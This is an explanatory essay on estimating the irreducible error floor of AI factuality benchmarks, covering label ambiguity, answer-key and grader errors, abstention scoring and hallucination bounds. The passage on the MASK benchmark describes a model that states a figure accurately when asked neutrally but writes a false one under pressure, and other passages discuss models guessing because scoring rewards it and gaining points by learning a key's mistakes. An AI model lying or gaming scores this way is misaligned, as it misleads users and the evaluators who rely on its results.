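# Estimating the irreducible error floor when evaluating model factuality

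## What an error floor is

The error floor of an evaluation is the lowest error rate that any model could reach on it, with the questions, labels and scoring rule held fixed. Statisticians have studied its formal version, the Bayes error, since at least the 1960s. It matters for language models because the tests themselves contain errors, and the best models now score high enough for those errors to noticeably affect their results.

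Suppose a model labels 1,000 statements true or false in a fact-checking test and agrees with the test's labels on 900 of them, so it scores 90%. Some of the other 100 answers may not be mistakes, because the statement may be too vague to have one right answer, or the label may be wrong and the model right. We can't tell from the score alone how many of the missing ten points are the model's fault.

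When a model disagrees with a fact-checking dataset's label, the model may be wrong less than half the time. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets. They then checked by hand 344 items on which a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges found no fault in the model's reasoning. Of these, 159 were ambiguous, 117 had a wrong label, and only 68 were errors by the model. The share of model errors among all disagreements would be higher than 68 in 344, because the filter dropped every disagreement with visibly bad reasoning. The safer figure is the share of all 1,749 items found to be defective, which is 276, or about 16%. This is a minimum, because nobody inspected the items on which all four models agreed with the label, and an earlier filter had already removed about 42% of the raw examples,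 mostly for statements too vague to verify.

### The Bayes error

To put a number on the floor, start from the label and forget the model for a moment. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that an item's label is "true". If η is 0.8, four in five labels from qualified people would be "true" and the fifth "false". A predictor that sees only the statement has to pick one answer. Its best pick is the likelier label, and it will still miss with probability min(η, 1 − η), the smaller of the two. The Bayes error is the average of that quantity over all items:

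Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η)

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, give the general definition, the lowest expected error of any classifier whatsoever, and note that for two classes it equals this average. Here it is on five statements, with invented probabilities:

| Statement | η | Best answer | min(η, 1 − η) |
|---|---|---|---|
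| Water contains hydrogen | 1.00 | true | 0.00 |
| Everest is the highest mountain on Earth | 0.95 | true | 0.05 |
| The Nile is the longest river in the world | 0.80 | true | 0.20 |
| A tomato is a vegetable | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |
| Napoleon was unusually short | 0.10 | false | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.85, so the floor is 0.85 / 5, or 17%. If a model has an expected error of 20% on this test, a better model can lower that by at most three percentage points. More than half of the floor comes from the tomato, which botanists call a fruit and cooks call a vegetable.

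The floor applies to expected error, which is averaged over labels drawn afresh each time. A model that had memorised the five labels in one particular answer key could still score 100% on that key without knowing anything more about tomatoes.

The definition also allows for any predictor, however well informed, so a fact too obscure for any existing model adds nothing to the floor if the people who label it agree. Limits that come from a model's training data are not part of the floor either. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a model's pretraining text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Better training data would remove that limit, so these errors are model failure, meaning errors that a better model would not make given the same input and scoring rule. *Bayes-Optimal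 BER and AUC* (2026) gives this distinction between a deficiency of the current model and the difficulty of the task as the reason for estimating the best achievable performance.

An item's soft label is the set of probabilities assigned to its possible answers, such as 0.8 for "true" and 0.2 for "false". An ordinary label, which consists of a single answer, is called a hard label. Researchers often use the share of annotators who chose each answer as the soft label.

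Tests with more than two possible answers need a more general formula for the error floor. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, write it as the average of 1 − max p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of label y given input x. The best predictor picks the most probable label and is wrong whenever the actual label is different. With two classes, 1 − max p(y|x) is again min(η, 1 − η).

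*More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) studies a dataset in which 100 annotators read a description and judged whether a second statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The error floor for each example is the share of votes that the best single answer misses. Given a boy selling fruit from a street cart, 90 annotators accepted that he is a street vendor and 10 chose "neither", so the floor is 10%. For the statement that a woman in a red hat and black coat is asleep, 87 annotators chose the most common answer, which leaves 13%. For cars "zooming past" people in a traffic jam, 82 did, which leaves 18%. Annotators disagreed most about the statement that a woman holding a child is asleep at home. 53 chose "neither" and 46 chose "definitely incorrect", so the best answer misses 47%. The average over the four examples is 22%.

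That figure is high because 100 votes were gathered only for items on which just three of the first five annotators had agreed. Gruber's group also warns against treating vote shares as true probabilities, which is a problem for the estimators in "Estimating the floor from repeated human labels".

### Reference answers, graders and abstention

Many factuality tests ask open questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. SimpleQA Verified (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 short questions built at Google, is typical. Each question has a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, and the reference answers together form the answer key. A grader, here a second language model, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last grade is for abstention, a response such as "I don't know".

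Deciding whether an answer matches the reference can take some judgement. One question asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. A grader has to judge whether that is close enough to be correct. When Haas and colleagues ran the automatic grader ten times on each response, near misses on numbers were among the responses it graded least consistently.

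The scoring rule determines how an abstention affects a model's score. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, but one answers the remaining 100 falsely and the other says "I don't know". Plain accuracy gives both 90%, although the second has said nothing false. SimpleQA Verified instead takes the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones, which gives the first model 90.0 and the second 94.7. Kalai and colleagues argue that plain accuracy, by far the more common rule, teaches models to guess, because a guess may earn a point and an abstention never does.

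### Four sources of measured error

A response can fail to earn a point for four reasons. The question may be ambiguous, the reference answer may be false (a key error), the grader may misjudge whether the response matches the reference answer, or the model may have failed. An abstention counts as model failure only if a better model would have answered.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks, reports all four. One ambiguous question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. In a key error, by contrast, the question has a definite answer and the key has the wrong one.

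In one grader error, on a problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but a rule-based grader gave no credit. Graders that rely only on reference answers seem to err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, in factual question answering, such a grader wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted 5.

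Real model failures also appear in the physics audit. On one problem, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals when the correct answer was the sum of the numbers themselves.

On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists could separate all the causes of error, except that they counted ambiguous questions and key errors together. They examined 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or the key was defective in 143 cases, the grader was wrong in 95, and the model was wrong in 12. The model's share is under 5%, but the sample is skewed, because a question that a strong model fails every time is more likely than usual to be defective. After the physicists removed the flawed items from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's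 accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. It still failed on about a fifth of its attempts at the remaining questions.

The first three sources don't simply add up to the floor, either, because the model gains undeserved points when the grader is lenient or when its answer matches a false reference answer.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The split between the floor and model failure is based on an older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard survey of it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, when the input doesn't settle the answer no matter who is looking at it. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, when it lacks knowledge it could have had. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the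 names come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. In the fact-checking test, the uncertainty about the tomato is mostly aleatoric, and the uncertainty about an obscure birthday is epistemic.

The uncertainty in a fair die roll depends on what the predictor can observe, even when the die stays the same. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity, the outcome would be certain and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain.

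Researchers also disagree when the input is fixed. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes several schools whose definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a model has worked out that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining explanations disagree, so the uncertainty is at its maximum. Another counts the remaining explanations, so the uncertainty is close to zero because only two are left. Or suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some researchers call the leftover error aleatoric because no straight line would do better, while others call it epistemic because a curve would.

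Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns part of this quarrel into a proof. The usual measure splits the uncertainty about an answer Y with the help of a hidden fact J:

total uncertainty about Y = average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows J + information that J carries about Y

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. But epistemic uncertainty usually means the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and Young constructs a case in which the second term doesn't match this definition. J is the result of a fair coin toss that nobody has seen. Every training example comes from one region, where the labels are random and unrelated to J. The test question comes from another region, where the label is J. Someone who knew J would answer perfectly, so all of the uncertainty falls in the second term. Yet more examples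 from the first region would not reduce it, while a single example from the second would remove it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data is collected, and adds a third category for uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove.

Using the Bayes error as the floor means choosing a side in some of these disputes. The Bayes error is the lowest error any possible predictor could achieve, so the floor excludes the error caused by the badly chosen straight line. It also assumes a fixed input, which rules out asking the user what they meant. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that a chatbot can often ask, and so reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. Whether an evaluation should hold the input fixed depends on its task, as discussed in "Deciding which errors count as irreducible".

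### Factuality and honesty

Everything so far concerns factuality, which is whether a statement is true. Honesty is whether the speaker believes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. It then measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing it with what the model says under pressure to mislead.

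The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally, but writes 5% in a press release because its instructions push it that way, is accurate but dishonest. A model that gives 14% both times is honest but inaccurate. In a comparison of 27 models, accuracy rose steeply with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). An ordinary factuality test only compares a model's statements with an answer key, so the errors of a model that scores 90% could include lies as well as mistakes.

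### Why the floor matters more as scores rise

Suppose that a fact-checking test has an error floor of 5%, so that five points of a model's measured error come from the test itself. A model that scores 60% has 40 points of error, 35 of which come from its own mistakes. For a model that scores 90%, the test accounts for half of the measured error. A model that scores 94% has a quarter less measured error than one that scores 92% (six points instead of eight), but two-thirds less error from its own mistakes (one point instead of three).

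Many benchmarks are now at the stage where this matters. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separate the top models. They note that reliable estimates of benchmark ceilings are rarely available, so they used the best score so far as a stand-in.

When the top models have similar scores, a few bad items can change their order. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. A small specialised model moved the other way on Seo and colleagues' fact-checking data, falling from second place to fifth.

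Developers also rely on such scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, are broken, and warns that flaws like these can make the safety case for a model misleading.

An estimate of the floor can also show that a score is too good. Ishida and colleagues point out that a model whose error is below the Bayes error has probably overfitted to the test set, because skill at the task alone can't reduce error that far.

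## Deciding which errors count as irreducible

The same question can have an error floor of 20%, 6% or almost zero, depending on where its label comes from. Suppose 80% of qualified annotators would call a statement "true" and 20% would call it "false". A model's best answer is "true", but if the test takes its label from one annotator picked at random, that answer will be marked wrong 20% of the time.

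Now suppose five annotators vote and the majority sets the label. The label is "false" only when at least three of the five say so, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The best answer is still "true", but it now misses only 5.8% of the time. That rate falls to about 0.04% with 25 annotators and almost to zero with a very large panel.

Majority voting lowers the floor much less when annotators are closely divided. If 55% of annotators would say "true", the best answer fails to match 45% of single labels and 41% of five-person majority votes. For the tomato, where opinion splits evenly, the floor stays at 50% for any odd number of voters.

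The right floor depends on why the annotators disagree. If the statement has a clear answer and a few annotators make mistakes, a majority vote removes them and the lower floor makes sense. If the annotators interpret the statement differently, the vote hides a real ambiguity, and a model loses points for an interpretation that a fifth of qualified people share.

### How the scoring rule changes the floor

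A test can also preserve annotator disagreement by asking the model for a probability and scoring it by its squared difference from the label. If the label is the soft label, 0.8, a model that answers 0.8 has an error of 0. If the label is one random annotator's vote (1 for "true", 0 for "false"), the same model has an average error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the lowest possible for any probability.

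| Label | What the model gives | Best response | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | an answer | "true" | 20% wrong |
| Majority of five | an answer | "true" | 5.8% wrong |
| Majority of 25 | an answer | "true" | 0.04% wrong |
| One random annotator | a probability | 0.8 | 0.16 (squared difference) |
| Soft label of 0.8 | a probability | 0.8 | 0 (squared difference) |

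Under some rules the best response is to say nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer that has probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. For the statement above, with a random annotator as judge, p is 0.8. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and answering "true" earns 0.6 points on average. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering "true" loses a full point on average and the model should abstain.

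### What more context can change

The floor depends on the input as well. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates a floor that extra context can lower from one that it can't. The starting point is a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone reads the question, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. No model that sees only the question can remove a larger share of the uncertainty, whatever its size or design.

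The ceiling is the fraction of the initial uncertainty that the question removes, not an accuracy. Suppose 1,024 answers are equally likely at first, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the question narrows them to two equally likely answers, which leaves 1 bit. The ceiling is then 0.9, but the best guess is still wrong half the time. The ceiling equals the best possible accuracy only when the ceiling is 1 and the Bayes error is zero.

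Majumdar then splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a resolvable gap and a subjective gap. The resolvable gap comes from existing information that someone could give the model, such as the year a question refers to. The subjective gap comes from matters with no fixed answer, such as whether a poem is good. Factual question answering has only a resolvable gap, so enough context could in principle reduce its error floor to zero.

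As evidence, Majumdar looked at where the top scores on various benchmarks have stalled, using Akhtar and colleagues' measure of saturation. Scores on saturated mathematics benchmarks have stalled close to 100%, while scores on most writing benchmarks have stalled well below it. Scores on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with many ambiguous questions, have also stalled well below 100%. The pattern fits the theory, but false reference answers would make scores stall in the same way.

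Majumdar also proves that when a question has several legitimate answers and the answer key lists one of them at random, scores from two runs with newly drawn keys won't be perfectly correlated. On 1,000 statements like the one above, the best possible model would average 80% against single annotators, but its score would vary from key to key with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

Majumdar includes both ambiguity and missing world knowledge in the resolvable gap, even though only the ambiguity adds to the floor. Search might also fix a wrong answer about an obscure birthday, but it would be making up for a weakness of the model.

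### Five kinds of hard factual question

It helps to sort hard questions by what would remove the error.

| Kind of question | Example | What would remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | How many phones are there in France? (Mobiles, landlines or both?) | Rewording the question |
| Time-dependent | Who is the prime minister of Japan? | A date in the question |
| Sources in conflict | When was Louis Armstrong born? (He said 4 July 1900; his baptismal record says 4 August 1901.) | Search, if one source is clearly better; otherwise naming the source in the question |
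| Unrecorded | What did Cleopatra eat on her tenth birthday? | Nothing, though abstention avoids a false answer |
| Rare in training data | What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | Search, or better training |

The underspecified and time-dependent questions add to the floor as long as their wording stays the same. Conflicting sources add to it only if the labels vary with the source. If every annotator relies on the baptismal record, a model that answers 1900 has made a reducible error.

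Unrecorded facts don't fit either of Majumdar's gaps. The question of what Cleopatra ate on her birthday has a definite answer, so it isn't subjective, but nobody can supply the information. The effect of such a question on the error floor depends on the answer key. A model can get it right every time if the reference answer is "nobody knows", but if the key holds somebody's guess, a model can match it only by luck or by having seen it.

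Errors on the dissertation question don't count toward the irreducible floor, because the title is on record. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots the question without web search, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists rare, outdated and conflicting training data among the causes of hallucination (plausible false statements by a model). The list is useful for someone training a model, but it doesn't settle which errors are irreducible. An error caused by outdated training data is a model failure if the question gives a date, but without a date, even a fully up-to-date model may answer for a different year than the annotator had in mind.

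Search also does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the model's best response.

### Key errors are a floor only for a truthful model

Suppose that 30 of a test's 1,000 reference answers are false. A model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those 30 and score 97%. To score 100%, a model would have to learn the key's mistakes and repeat them.

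The truthful model therefore has a floor of 3%, while the Bayes error may be zero, because it also allows for a predictor that gives the wrong answer wherever the key does. Whether it is zero depends on whether the key's mistakes can be predicted from the questions. Nobody could predict a random typing error in a new key, so every model loses a point on that question. Popular misconceptions, however, produce predictable errors. If most annotators believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, a large panel will label that statement "true" nearly every time, and a model that shares the belief will match the label.

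Models can learn such mistakes in at least two ways. The test's answers may have leaked into the training data, or the people who wrote the key may have relied on the same faulty sources that the models were trained on. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models can repeat errors from their training text.

This can rank the wrong model first. A model that has learned all 30 false answers and makes 20 other mistakes scores 98%, while a model that is right about everything scores 97%. The floor for a truthful model is therefore the more useful of the two for a test of factuality, since it is undesirable for a developer to gain the last three points by teaching the model falsehoods. "Auditing the reference answers" covers how common key errors are in practice.

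### Why pretrained models make false statements

Models will still get questions wrong on a test that has no defects. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model, one that has only learned to imitate a large body of text, will state falsehoods. People sometimes cite results like this as proof that hallucination is irreducible.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Their Is-It-Valid task is to tell the two apart in a test where half the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random.

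Any language model can be tested this way by counting a statement as accepted if its probability under the model is above 1/E, and as rejected otherwise.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share a of the E errors. Each of these a × E errors has a probability above 1/E, so when the model writes freely, it will produce one of them with a probability of at least a.

Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share r of the valid text. A model that imitates the text well will produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text, so they will make up about r of its output. The valid ones can make up at most V/E of the output, because there are only V of them and none has a probability above 1/E. The remaining low-probability statements must be errors.

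The misclassification rate on the test is m = (a + r)/2. Adding the two kinds of error together gives

share of false statements ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ is the gap between the real text and the model's output in the share of high-probability statements. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer prompts, with V and E counted for each prompt.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of the birthday test, at least about 19.5% minus δ of its birthday statements must be false.

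The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, although errors in the text should only raise the model's error rate. It also requires wrong answers to greatly outnumber valid ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so V/E is at least 1 and the formula gives no useful bound (a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option). Finally, δ has to be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small, because whenever δ isn't zero, the model could imitate the text better by scaling the probabilities of its high-probability statements up or down.

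In the formula, m will be large for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. To get a number out of the formula, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. A model that imitates the text will state those unseen birthdays about as often as the text does, but it can only guess them.

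Let q be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and N the number of training examples. If each answer is random and independent of the others, then with a probability of at least 99%

share of false statements ≥ q − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound includes correction terms that are large for small datasets. When q, the share of birthdays seen once, is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate before subtracting δ is 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The familiar version of this result omits the correction terms and puts the minimum at 20%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate is close to q, so the bound can't be much improved for models that match the text this well.

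### Whether abstention makes hallucination avoidable

The bound doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable for a model that may abstain. For example, a model could answer "I don't know" to every birthday question after training on text that gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. The model rejects every real date and accepts no wrong ones, so a is 0, r is 90% and m is 45%. But "I don't know" makes up all of the model's output and only 10% of the text, so δ is 90%. The formula then gives 90% − 0.5% − 90% = −0.5%, which is consistent with the model making no false statements.

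The theorem describes a trade-off between making errors and departing from the training text. A pretrained model cannot avoid this trade-off because it is trained only to imitate that text. Later training can make the model say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the text. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Their counterexample is a program that answers using a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

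They blame the hallucination that persists after this later training on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". Their argument is about incentives, and they don't measure how much of the guessing the scoring has caused.

Mohsin and colleagues make a much broader claim, that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. In their main proof, they list all possible models and inputs, then define the "truth" so that it contradicts model 1 on input 1, model 2 on input 2, and so on, which makes every model wrong on at least one input. Because this truth is constructed to contradict the models, the proof doesn't show that errors about birthdays or rivers are unavoidable. It also counts any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, so even a model that always says "I don't know" would hallucinate.

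According to a further theorem, each model fails on infinitely many inputs. The printed proof has a slip and contradicts each model only once, because it chooses the model to contradict on input k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k. Returning to each model infinitely often would fix the proof, but the ground truth would still be invented to make the models fail.

Their result on the halting problem is about a real question, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so any model forced to answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. A model allowed to abstain could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" if it doesn't, and never say anything false.

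These computational limits are not part of the Bayes error. Every program either stops or runs forever, so the question determines the answer, and the Bayes error allows for any predictor, even one that no computer could run. Majumdar objects that the inevitability proofs show failure must happen somewhere but not how much to expect on a given task. The reliability ceiling does quantify this, but it limits how much a model can get right, which doesn't mean the model must say something false about the rest.

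### How often models guess

If false answers were unavoidable wherever knowledge runs out, we would expect models to guess at broadly similar rates. They don't. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, which launched it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, as Artificial Analysis (2025) describes. Besides accuracy, it reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

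wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

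Argon also answers fewer questions, perhaps because it has less factual knowledge. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions. All entries are rounded, and some are calculated from the published scores. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
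| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives about eleven times as many wrong answers. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. If it subtracted 9 points, as at t = 0.9, the same answers would give Argon about 30 and Fable 5.1 about −130. That comparison is a little unfair, since the models were not told about the higher penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

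Most of the wrong answers are therefore model failures. For defective questions to account for all of Fable 5.1's wrong answers, about 22 questions in every 100 would have to be defective, and Argon would have to have abstained on nearly all of them or matched their faulty keys. The table doesn't show how many correct answers Argon gave up by being cautious. Carbon answers ten more questions in every 100 correctly than Argon and still has a low hallucination rate, so caution probably explains only part of Argon's lower accuracy.

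Errors in the key can also distort the hallucination rate. If 30 of 1,000 reference answers are false, a truthful model that knows everything will fail to match the key 30 times and never abstain, so its hallucination rate will be 30/30, or 100%.

A revision of AA-Omniscience in October 2026 may have reduced this effect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the older questions, and its rate on the new set is 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had errors. Dropping easy questions shouldn't matter much, because correct answers don't enter the formula. Repairing defective ones could matter a lot for a model that gives so few wrong answers. But if repairs explained all of Argon's improvement, GPT-6 Astra's rate should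 have dropped by several points too, and it only went from 51% to 50%. Some of Argon's improvement may just come from the new questions, if it is better at abstaining on those when it can't answer correctly.

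## Estimating the floor from repeated human labels

The formula for the error floor requires a soft label for every item, but most tests provide only one hard label per item. One can estimate the soft labels by asking several people to label each item and measuring how their answers split. This works fairly well with dozens of careful annotators per item. With only three, the estimated floor can be half the true value, and with careless annotators it can be far too high.

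### Averaging the soft labels

Suppose for now that we know the soft labels exactly. Ishida and colleagues apply the Bayes error formula to a sample of n items, which means averaging min(η, 1 − η) over them, where η is again the probability that an item's label is "true". This needs no model, and it doesn't even need the items. A hospital could estimate the floor for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence alone, without storing any patient records. On average the estimate equals the true floor, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ it lies within

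√(ln(2/δ) / (8n))

of it. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 items and 0.7 points for 10,000.

*Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends the method to M possible answers, using the general formula from the first section. The margin becomes (1 − 1/M) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With two answers, the margin is the same as before. With ten answers and 1,000 items, it is 3.9 points.

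Both margins cover only random variation in which items were sampled, not errors in the soft labels, which are usually the bigger problem.

### Few votes make the floor look too low

In practice, researchers compute a plug-in estimate by putting vote shares into the formula as if they were the true probabilities. For the tomato in the first section, opinion splits evenly and the floor is 50%. Three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 1/3. The average estimate is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 25%, half the true floor. With one annotator per item, the estimate is always 0.

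The bias arises because we use the same votes to pick the best answer and to score it. The answer with more votes counts as the best one, so its vote share tends to overstate how likely it really is. Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if we know in advance which answer is truly likelier, because we can then count the votes against that answer even on items where it lost the vote. This is of limited practical use, since people who have that information rarely need the estimate.

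With three annotators, the plug-in estimate for an item averages η(1 − η). The table shows how the estimate changes for the five statements from the first section as the number of annotators grows.

| Annotators per statement | Tomato | Nile | All five statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 31% | 19% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 44% | 20% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 46% | 20% | 16.2% |
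| True floor | 50% | 20% | 17.0% |

Ten annotators are enough to estimate the floor for the Nile item, but even with 100, the estimate for the tomato item is four points too low. Nearly all of the remaining bias comes from items on which opinion is close to evenly split.

Ishida and colleagues also proved a limit on this bias, but it is too loose to be useful. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, work it out for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that they sorted into animals and vehicles. With about 50 votes on each of 10,000 images, the old limit says that the estimate could be off by 0.557. The floor for two classes can't exceed 0.5, so this rules nothing out. (The older paper prints the formula with an extra factor of 2, which would give about 0.415 and isn't much better.)

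Their new limit depends on how ambiguous each item is. The plug-in estimate is never too high on average, and for an item with m votes it falls short by at most the smaller of

η(1 − η) / (m × |2η − 1|)  and  √(π / (2m))

For the Nile with 50 votes, the first expression gives about half a percentage point. For the tomato, the first expression is infinite, so the second applies and gives 17.7 points, compared with an actual shortfall of 5.6 points. As the number of votes m grows, the first limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the second more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m.

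To use this without knowing η, we need an upper limit E on the floor, such as the error rate of a good classifier. The best classifier in the comparison had an error of 0.05% on the animal-or-vehicle task. If the floor is no higher than that, at most 0.8% of the images can have an individual floor above 6.2%, because a larger share would push the average over 0.05%. The slow limit applies to those images, which add at most 0.14 percentage points to the bias. The rest fall under the fast limit and add at most 0.13. Together, these limit the bias to 0.00276, or 0.276 percentage points, which is about 200 times tighter than the old limit.

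### What two labels per item can show

Two labels per item are enough to bound the floor from above and below. Two people who label an item independently disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), which equals 2e(1 − e), where e = min(η, 1 − η) is the item's own floor.

The floor is at most d, the share of items on which two people's labels differ. Using the first person's label as the prediction of the second's gives an error rate of d, and the best possible predictor can't do worse than that.

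For the lower limit, solve d = 2e(1 − e) for e. The answer is exact if every item is equally ambiguous. If some items are more ambiguous than others, the true floor is higher than this, because e rises faster and faster as disagreement grows. Together,

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ floor ≤ d

If annotators disagree on 10% of items, the floor lies between 5.3% and 10%. It is 5.3% if every item splits annotators about 95 to 5, and 10% if a fifth of the items split them 50 to 50 and everyone agrees on the rest.

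Four labels per item would help tell these two cases apart. On a 1,000-item test, we would expect about 75 items to split two against two if the disagreement came from items whose labels were effectively coin flips, but only about 15 if it were spread evenly across all items.

Sampling error also affects the limits. If two annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, the 95% interval for d is about 8.1% to 11.9%, which widens the range for the floor to 4.3% to 11.9%.

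This range is also better than the plug-in estimate when each item has three labels. With three votes, the plug-in estimate averages exactly d/2, which is below the lower limit whenever there is any disagreement. For the five statements, d is 21.9% and the range is 12.5% to 21.9%, which includes the true floor of 17%. The plug-in estimate is 11%.

### Annotator agreement is not a ceiling

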